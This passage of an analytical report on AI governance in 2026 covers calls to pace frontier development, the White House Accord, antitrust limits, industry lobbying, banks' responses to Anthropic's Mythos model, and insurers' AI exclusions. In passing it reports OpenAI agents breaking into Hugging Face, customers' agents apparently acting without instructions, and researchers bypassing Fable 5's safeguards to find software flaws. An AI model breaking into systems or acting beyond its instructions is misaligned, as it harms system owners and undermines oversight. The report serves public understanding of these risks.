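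Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Only Altman added a promise, which was to admit embedded evaluators as Anthropic was doing. Musk and Hassabis made no commitments for their companies in the posts that Berkowitz quotes. Musk had signed the 2023 letter and then launched his own AI company within months, so his agreement is a poor guide to what that company, now part of SpaceX, will do. Berkowitz wrongly says that Musk had stayed out of previous calls for a slowdown, and so presents his support as a shock.

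Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023. He now explained that slowing down then would have made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act independently, and he compared studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can investigate. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

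This answers a common criticism of pauses, that they only postpone the danger. It also means a slowdown can be judged by whether companies use the extra time for more safety research, since a company that didn't would gain very little from it. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast".

### Amodei's plan, from easiest to hardest

Amodei proposed one step for single companies, one for democracies and one for the world, and said they need not happen strictly in order. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also gives his ranking of possible global agreements by difficulty. The table combines the two lists.

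| Proposal | Who has to agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company by itself | The company sets the terms of access |
| Common safety standards in democracies | Rival companies | Companies differ over which tests matter |
| Limits on the speed of unchecked progress in democracies | Rival companies and their governments | Competition law and the lead over China |
| A ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | The United States, China and others | Detecting secret violations |
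| Testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | The same governments | Letting foreigners examine valuable models |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The same governments | Measuring the speed |

The global ban may be easier to agree on than a limit among democracies on the speed of AI development, because no government would have to give up anything it openly wants. But it would address only one kind of misuse and do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

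For the hardest proposal, Amodei argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and might be much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals who distrust each other might accept a limit, since both can gain from it. It is less helpful on enforcement, because satellites could count missile silos but can't detect how much a model has improved.

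Amodei also accepted that democracies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down by themselves. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and, at full speed, would build a dangerously capable system in 12 months. Chinese developers would then build theirs in 21 months. The Americans could therefore delay by up to nine months in total without losing first place. That is less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down too.

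Willison quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also backs three bills on chip controls. If Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, the nine-month figure is also an underestimate, because a slower leader would give them less to copy.

However, the two aims can conflict, because a government losing access to chips has less reason to cooperate with the country withholding them. Amodei supports keeping export controls firmly in place while negotiating about safety. In his November essay, he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps suggest that some cooperation can survive the restrictions, although a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of AI development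 because it doesn't require either side to slow down.

### Who should set the pace?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected to a few firms writing the rules. Smaller developers have a particular reason to worry about a limit on how fast companies can improve their models. If every company had to improve at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead for good. But if the limit applied only to the most advanced models, other companies could catch up. Amodei's three steps don't specify which models the limit would cover, so it is unclear whether pacing would protect Anthropic from competition.

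Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei, though very concerned about the danger, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI postponed its own, so delay was possible. Amodei could reply that he wants most of the restraint to come from governments. His November outline for legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, accept embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally.

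Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes his view that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single weak national law and protection from liability. Amodei's positions are hard to explain as an attempt to escape responsibility, though they don't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure.

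In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for the people who bear the risk, but it would need governments to enforce its decisions and would take time to organise. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, the assembly might be formed too late to make the first decisions, though it could help with later ones.

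David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge is fair for measures that a company can take alone without much harm to its business. Altman partly conceded this when he said, according to ABC News, that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. The challenge is less fair for longer slowdowns, because a company that slowed down alone for a year or more could lose its customers without delaying the industry by much.

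President Trump rejected the idea. While visiting Ireland he said pacing would give China an advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just taken. Altman returned to the subject at the Security Council the following week.

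The Trump administration had nonetheless already slowed some releases. In the two months before the July statement, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full roll-out of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reports. These measures interrupted sales for longer than most of the voluntary interruptions did, but they did not necessarily slow development, because a company can keep improving a model it isn't allowed to sell. They show that the government can restrain frontier developers quickly.

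Verification is the most serious practical problem. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a broken promise can publish the finding if the company's terms allow it, but cannot fine anyone or stop a training run. Amodei's November proposals would partly address this objection by requiring evaluators by law.

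Even an evaluator with legal powers would struggle to enforce a speed limit. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, and reasonable analyses of the benchmarks still gave estimates of the company's speed from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the legal limit were 1.5 times, Anthropic could have been well within it or far above it. Governments could instead limit the computing power companies use for training. That would be easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. It would also be less accurate, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips.

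### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

Any company may slow down on its own, but US competition law, known as antitrust, restricts what rivals may agree to do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the justification, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. A company that violates the act can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and its executives can face up to ten years in prison. Customers or rivals who prove that they lost money because of a violation can recover three times the amount.

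A 1969 case shows how antitrust law could apply to an agreement to slow AI development. The Justice Department sued four American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution from cars. The companies settled that year. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly held back technology that would have protected the public, AI companies would be holding back technology that might endanger it. But both agreements would stop rivals from competing in research, and antitrust law is meant to protect that competition.

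A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought it dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by saying racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

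Amodei therefore has good reason to write that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The disagreement is partly about what the companies need to discuss. They can share alignment research, warn each other about incidents and help write open technical standards at fairly low legal risk. Asking the government for regulation is also generally lawful, even when rivals do it together, so the July statement was fairly safe. Agreeing on how much computing power each company will use, or when it will release its next model, is much riskier legally.

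An exemption broad enough to cover those subjects could also help companies fix prices or keep out newcomers, so Congress would need to limit it carefully. The president already has a narrower tool in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives companies that follow the rules a defence against antitrust claims. The simplest solution is for the government itself to limit how fast companies develop AI, because a company that obeys a federal limit has made no agreement with its rivals and needs no exemption.

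The companies have reason to be careful in the meantime, because the threat of litigation is real. An antitrust lawsuit was filed against four AI companies in September, although the filing doesn't show that a court would agree with the claims.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after he called the argument for pacing AI development a conspiracy, Trump persuaded six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop models and rent out computing power, did not sign.

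Basu describes a deliberately light one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also reports that the accord is voluntary. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

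The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
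| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Basic company rules that those safeguards must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

The promised controls include checks to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The July break-ins fit that description well. If the controls work, they would make one route to loss of control less likely. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31.

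They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. The companies set their own minimum standards and only "aim" to have a board committee meet. The published deadlines don't limit how fast a company may develop more capable models, so a company could meet all of them while speeding up development.

The accord matters most for signatories that had promised little before. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give outside evaluators more access than auditors normally get. Meta's leaders had mostly avoided discussing extinction, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called warnings about it irresponsible, but both companies have now accepted outside auditing in principle. Huang probably found accepting audits easier than endorsing a slowdown, because he has always treated safety as an engineering problem.

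### What companies say about regulation and what they pay for

Companies that publicly welcome regulation can still pay people to weaken it. Anthropic's record is more consistent. It backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois before calling for mandatory testing, The Decoder reports. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

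The other side had much more money. Leading the Future, a fund set up to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than six times Anthropic's gift. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's AI safety law and has accused OpenAI of fighting mandatory audits. Meta has its own political funds, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that it was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. These sums date from before the last months of the campaign, so the final totals may be much higher.

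Brockman spent his own money, not OpenAI's, but he is one of the company's most senior leaders. When Altman calls for pacing and Brockman finances a campaign against the sponsor of a safety law, voters and legislators could reasonably wonder which of them speaks for OpenAI. The positions can be reconciled, since Leading the Future's organisers say they want one national set of rules in place of many state laws, and ABC News reports that Altman welcomed a "federal framework". But Congress had not passed a framework for frontier safety by early December. Until it does, defeating state laws would leave developers with fewer binding rules.

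Spending on ordinary lobbying is smaller. According to their disclosures to Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, from chips to copyright, and don't show which side it took. OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, so both companies were becoming more active in Washington well before they called for a slowdown there.

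Amodei promised in June to put substantial money behind his legislative proposals. Anthropic's $20 million was a large political donation but a small sum for the company, which took in that much about every four hours in the spring of 2026. The donation is better evidence of the company's position than a speech, because the money went to people who want to regulate AI companies, including Anthropic. But it only weakly suggests that the company considers such laws urgent, because its opponents were prepared to spend several times as much.

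### What has slowed since September

Anthropic has done the most to act on its words. It delayed training for six weeks, introduced a 14-day wait before using new models in research and paused general releases. OpenAI paused training before Amodei's essay and after a break-in, so its pause is little help in judging whether the September promises changed anything. SpaceX and Google DeepMind have announced no comparable delay, though their endorsements did not commit them to one.

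OpenAI also took out of use the unreleased prototype involved in the July break-in. The company said that it had never meant the prototype for the public, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the system and restricted researchers' access. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the incident may have crossed the "critical" level in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company has promised to halt development. OpenAI had not confirmed this when she wrote. The effect of such a promise depends heavily on who decides whether that level has been reached.

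Releases have continued at much the same rate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two months after GPT-5.6. On 29 September, the day it signed the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Sol, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked among the leading models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security. Amodei announced the pause in general releases the same month.

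Release dates are an imperfect measure of pacing, because a company may sell a model it finished months ago while training nothing new, or train at full speed and release nothing. Amodei also promised only enough time to make each model safe, not fewer releases. Still, if developers were spending much longer on safety checks, the gaps between major models would probably have started to grow, and at OpenAI they have not.

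The companies' spending shows even less restraint. Basu notes that on the day Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Delaying the sale did not deprive OpenAI of money to grow. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and has committed more than $530 billion to computing power over most of the next decade. Neither company has published what proportion of its computing power it uses for safety research.

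METR's finding that Anthropic has been progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before cannot settle the question either, because it covers the year to October 2026, almost all of it before the company's November delays. It shows the problem Amodei wanted to solve, but not whether he has solved it. Repeating the measurement in 2027 would test that. The figure should fall if Anthropic is pacing itself. If it stays near 1.9 or rises, the delays will have been too small to offset the help that AI gives its own developers. Amodei has not named a target, so nobody can yet say what rate of progress would keep his promise.

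## What companies that buy and use AI have changed

Most companies will never train a frontier model, so slowing development and setting capability thresholds don't apply to them. They can still choose which AI to buy, what to let it do and how to manage without it. Large banks made expensive changes of this kind in 2026, nearly all to defend against cyberattacks. No bank, retailer or manufacturer appears to have said publicly that it changed its spending, suppliers or plans because AI might cause human extinction.

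### What a customer can do about a risk it does not create

A company that uses AI can try to survive an AI-related disaster, avoid contributing to one, or influence AI developers. A bank, for example, can keep backups that let it reopen after an attack. A company can reduce its chance of contributing to a disaster by requiring human approval before an AI agent moves money or operates machinery. It can influence developers through what it buys and what its leaders say in public.

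Planning to survive a disaster makes sense for a company only if some of its customers would survive too. A bank that can restore its accounts within a day is well protected against an attack on the payment system, but its backups would be useless if humanity went extinct. Avoiding contributing to a disaster matters most for companies whose systems many others depend on. A power company that lets an AI agent control its network gives a misaligned system, or a person misusing one, a way to harm millions of people.

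A customer's influence over an AI developer depends on how much of the developer's revenue it provides. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a bank that spent $100 million a year on Anthropic's models would provide about 0.15% of it. Forty such banks acting together would provide about 6%, which a developer could not easily ignore.

Competition also discourages restraint among companies that use AI. A company that limits its AI agents pays for the extra staff time while its rivals save money. *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) reports one workplace expert's view that employers face their own prisoner's dilemma over deployment. A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation gave a big boost to the case for slowing down, *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026)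 argued that companies were already adopting AI far too slowly.

### The banks' response to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not make it generally available. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about it. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Canadian officials discussed the model with their country's banks that Friday.

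JPMorgan was the only bank among the 12 organisations that launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic's joint defence programme. Partners use Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the others. In it, Anthropic promises them and about 40 more organisations that maintain critical software up to $100 million of free use. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic also said it would give British financial institutions access to the programme, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. Amari's *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*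 (2026) reports that Japanese banks made their own arrangements with Google and Anthropic.

Software flaws have proved harder to fix than to find. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the software, write a repair, and test and install it without breaking anything else. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had repaired less than 1% of the serious flaws it had found, according to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and called checking and repair the new bottleneck.

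Repairing the flaws that Mythos finds may cost far more than finding them. Anthropic planned to charge $25 for every million tokens (small units of text) that Mythos reads and $125 for every million it writes, once the free credits ran out. A scan that read a billion tokens and wrote 100 million would cost $37,500. Kobie (2026) reported in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* that the consultants were temporary and were hired to work through the repairs. At a guess of $1,000 a day each, they would cost $1 million a day.

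By December some banks resented the cost of defending against AI threats. Dimon compared paying AI companies for this protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The Financial Times reported that HSBC was redirecting its technology staff towards cyber defence, and that an executive at a large US bank expected updating systems to cost more than AI saved through higher productivity. The executive's forecast is plausible, because in a survey by the investment bank D.A. Davidson, banks expected AI to cut their expenses by only about 5% over two to three years, and just 11% could measure any savings yet.

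These are real changes of strategy, because the banks are spending money and staff time that they would otherwise have used elsewhere. The banks are doing this to survive, and a successful attack on several large banks at once could be a catastrophe for the economy. The repairs may also slightly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and better-defended software would leave a misaligned system fewer places to break into. But the banks have explained their spending as protection against attackers and have not made this argument.

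### Boards, and limits on what agents may do

More boards now say that they oversee AI. The accounting firm EY reported in October 2025 that 40% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed had given a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee, which also supervises the company's accounts, often got this job. A committee can demand answers from managers, but outsiders can't tell much about which risks it discusses just from knowing that it exists. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 71 report some measure against AI risks, though few of them acknowledge any risk close to a catastrophe.

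Evidence of limits on agents is more specific. Bank of America has approved more than 300 uses of AI and fully implemented 34 (Almazora, 2026, *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*). An approval process lets managers refuse a dangerous use before it starts, although the gap between the two numbers may reflect slow technology projects more than caution. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, tested an agent that analysed employees' messages to find the causes of conflict at work, but never put it into wider use. Its head of personnel said that a manager ought to talk to employees about such conflict, a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk (Stoller, 2026, *AI disruption arrived 6 years early*).

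The strictest limits apply to other people's agents. By October 2026 banks were finding that customers had given their passwords to AI agents, some of which seemed to have acted without instructions. According to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026), JPMorgan and other banks took steps to block these agents. The banks said they had seen no rogue agents or hacks affecting customers' money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, replied that banks should let customers grant agents limited access, starting with permission to read an account but not move money.

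Blocking agents protects customers, but it also protects the banks' profits. Many people leave cash in accounts that pay almost no interest, and an agent could move it overnight to one that pays more. If millions of agents did this at once, a bank could lose deposits faster than it could raise cash to replace them. Mills reports that an economist has raised the possibility of such a bank run. It would be a serious financial crisis, and better alignment would not prevent it, because the agents would be doing what their owners wanted.

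JPMorgan is less restrictive about its own agents. Its chief information officer, Lori Beer, described this as a crucial time for "appropriately balancing risk and innovation", according to *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* (Holland, 2026). The bank has nearly 1,000 AI applications in use, and its new agents can work for hours without human input, according to an earlier InvestmentNews report that Almazora links to. The bank is therefore giving AI more independence in the same year that its chief executive has warned that agents may not act properly on people's behalf. This need not be reckless, since the bank can test its own agents and cut off their access.

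### Nearly three weeks without two models

A company that depends on AI also has to plan for losing access to it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

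The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Customers did not all regain access at the same time, according to the dates Anthropic gave.

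| Customer | When access returned |
|---|---|
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Fable 5 users on Anthropic's own services | 1 July |
| Fable 5 users on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services | After 1 July, with no date promised |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, wanting Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 1 July |
| Users of Anthropic's other models | Never lost it |

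According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos. A British or Japanese bank with the same contract and the same need could still have waited longer. Fable also came back slightly changed, with a new filter that rejected harmless programming requests more often.

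MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back* says customers in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost tools that were part of their daily operations. Some probably did, but the models had been on sale for only three days, which gave hospitals and banks very little time to test them and come to depend on them. The companies most likely to have been hurt were those whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. Others could go back to the model they had used the week before. The same order would have done far more damage if the model had been in use for a year.

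### What a customer could have prepared

The simplest precaution would have been to keep each important system on a named, tested model and approve every upgrade. Customers also needed to know where they were using the withdrawn models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends listing every direct and indirect connection, including models inside purchased software. It also advises checking where requests go when a model fails. A company could otherwise keep sending data to a forbidden model, or to a substitute that its contracts don't allow.

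Many companies already had a second supplier. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 81% of large companies use three or more families of AI models, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. But a company that uses one model for customer service and another for programming can't necessarily substitute one for the other. Instructions written for one model may work badly on the other, and a bank may have to repeat its safety and privacy checks. Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, argues that a system's design determines whether a model's withdrawal causes an outage or a smooth switch. A company can test this by turning off its main model for a day.

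A second American supplier gives less protection than it seems to, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, DW reported. If two suppliers are each unavailable 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If half of each supplier's downtime instead comes from government orders that affect both at once, both are down about 1% of the time, or 25 times as often.

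A company could avoid this problem by running a freely available model on its own computers, where no supplier could switch it off. Such a model would probably be weaker. It would also be harder to withdraw if it turned out to be dangerous, so a step that protects one company's operations could make a loss of control harder to stop.

Keeping an older system or enough trained staff to work without AI avoids that conflict. If banks, hospitals and power companies can manage for a month without a model, a developer or government can shut it down in an emergency without stopping payments or cutting off electricity. If they can't, officials may wait too long to act. Keeping this backup is probably the most useful thing an ordinary company can do about loss of control, and it also makes commercial sense. But it is expensive to keep people trained for work that AI normally does, and 53% of the chief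 executives in KPMG's survey planned job cuts in some areas.

### Dimon's coalition and the power of the customer

Dimon has said more about frontier AI than most other customers. In April he told investors that JPMorgan was "very well protected", though AI had made protecting it harder, according to CIO Dive (2026). American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* reported that at an Anthropic event in May, he called Mythos "very high risk" and praised Anthropic for giving people time to study it before a wider release. By July he was comparing unrestricted access to Mythos to giving individuals ballistic missiles, and defending the government's limits on its release.

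Dimon's support for those limits put JPMorgan at little disadvantage, because the bank had been among the first to get the model. Smaller banks had more to lose from a slow release. Dimon denied that the government wanted to keep them out, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians 'ballistic missiles'*. He has not called for slower development, and in October he said it was impossible to stop AI and that people would have to "manage the hell out of it".

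In July he also began calling other chief executives to build a coalition on AI risk. Almazora, citing Reuters, reports that more than 40 companies in banking, energy, telecommunications and transport had joined by early August. The coalition grew out of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan founded with Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. Members want to agree on the risks and the safeguards they need, and to coordinate with regulators.

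A coalition of that size could agree to buy only from developers that accept embedded evaluators or report serious incidents promptly, although competition lawyers would have to examine any joint boycott. Almazora mentions no such plan. One bank's chief executive told the Financial Times that his bank had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except repairing the weaknesses that frontier models expose. That bank is choosing most of its suppliers on price, which gives developers no reason to spend more on safety.

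Banks also can't rely on their regulators to make up the difference. A June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complains that the administration has sharply cut the number of bank examiners while the threat from AI is growing. Bessent warned a handful of very large banks at his April meeting, but examiners are the ones who check whether the other banks have acted.

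### What advisers recommend

Most advice to companies about catastrophic AI risk would be the same if extinction were impossible. After the Mythos announcement, Sullivan & Cromwell told companies to install software fixes faster, check their software suppliers, limit who can access each system and get better at detecting intruders. The firm added that "None of these recommended measures is new", and a good security manager would have recommended them in 2016. The advice is still sound, and it may help a bank or water company prevent a catastrophe.

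| Advice | Who gives it | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Repair software faster, check suppliers, limit access, detect intruders | Sullivan & Cromwell | The company, and the public if its systems are critical |
| List every use of a model and review substitutes in advance | Greenberg Traurig | The company's operations and its compliance with the law |
| Set clear rules before letting an AI agent into the company | Sarah Franklin of the software company Lattice, in Stoller | The company and its staff |
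| Regulate frontier AI | Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school | The public |

Of the recommendations in the table, only Werbach's, in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point* (2026), deals with the source of the danger. It is advice for governments, so a company can follow it only by lobbying. Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that Werbach's Wharton colleague Ethan Mollick thinks talk of doom distracts people from more immediate threats, so the two would give executives conflicting answers about what to worry about.

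Consultancies often use catastrophic language for lesser risks. Cognizant, which sells technology services, says that 30% of jobs face "existential" change, meaning that AI could transform or replace them. Banks' plans for the "day after" an AI disaster cover protecting accounts, reassuring customers and keeping operations running after a very large attack. These plans sound closer to existential risk, but Mills points out that regulators already require such planning from critical industries. Banks would have to do it even if their leaders thought the danger of AI was exaggerated.

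Advice aimed at loss of control would include steps that ordinary risk management doesn't. A company would practise working without AI for weeks, in case every supplier became unavailable at once. It would refuse to give any agent unsupervised control of equipment that could kill people, even if the agent had a better safety record than the staff. It would pay more for a model whose developer let outsiders inspect its work. Neither law firm recommends any of these steps to its clients.

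## How insurers and investors treat the risk

Insurers and investors risk their own money on their judgements, so an insurance contract or a share price is better evidence of what they believe than a speech, but only if someone can collect the money when a prediction comes true.

An insurance policy that paid $1 billion if AI caused human extinction would be worthless however likely extinction was, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the money. An investor who correctly bet on extinction couldn't spend the winnings either. Extinction would also make every other investment worthless, so fear of it is no reason to prefer government bonds to shares in an AI company. Insurers and investors reveal much more about disasters that people would survive, because claims would still have to be paid.

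### What insurers have excluded

Most business policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it, so insurers have generally had to cover AI losses that fit the ordinary terms. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In 2025 insurers began to end this coverage by adding exclusions, clauses that list the losses a policy won't pay for.

The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote the broadest AI exclusion, which it called "absolute", for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, and for claims about a company's statements on AI, including its assessment of threats from AI. A policy with this exclusion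 could therefore pay nothing to directors whom investors sue for playing down AI's dangers.

Other insurers asked state regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* summarises a November 2025 Financial Times report that named AIG and Great American as well as Berkley. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

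| Insurer | What it did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| W. R. Berkley | Introduced the "absolute" exclusion | National Law Review |
| AIG | Sought permission for exclusions, with "no plans to implement" them at once | Tom's Hardware |
| Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers | Sought permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies | PYMNTS |
| Chubb | Sought the same permission; agreed to cover some AI incidents, but none that could affect many clients at once | PYMNTS; Tom's Hardware |
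| QBE | Added limited cover for fines under the EU's AI Act | Tom's Hardware |
| CFC | Wrote explicit AI cover into seven kinds of policy | CSIS |

The MIT study of corporate documents found that Berkshire acknowledged none of 24 AI risks, yet its insurance business evidently thought some AI losses likely enough to request the option of not paying for them.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, published three optional AI exclusions, making such exclusions much easier for insurers to adopt. The widest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the form defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Of the other two forms, one applies only to claims such as libel, and the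 other only to injury and damage from products and completed work.

State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April, but insurers with approval may not be using them. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but said nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal.

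### Why linked claims cost more

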